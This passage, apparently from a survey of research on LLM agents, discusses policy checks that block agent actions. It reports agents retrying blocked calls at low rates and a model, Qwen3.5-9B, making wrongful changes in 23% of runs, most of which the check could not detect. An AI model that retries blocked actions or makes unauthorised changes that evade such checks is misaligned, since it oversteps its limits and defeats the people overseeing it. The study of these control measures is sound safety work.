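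Gumaan found that small models often repeated failed commands because those commands stayed in their context. A blocked action also stays in the agent's context, but in *AgentLTL* (2026), where each block came with a warning, agents rarely made the same call again on the next turn. The repeat rate was 0.16% for one type of rule and 4.08% for the type with the most repeats.

A check can avoid overextension if it enforces exactly what the policy says. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a check, built from a written policy, that stopped every violation a program could recognize from the state of the task, without blocking any action that a correct solution needed. But many errors can't be recognized from that state. Qwen3.5-9B made wrongful changes in 23% of its runs, while the check's rules would have flagged only 3%. In an office, such a check could confirm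 that a manager had approved a message, but not that the agent had attached the document the manager meant.
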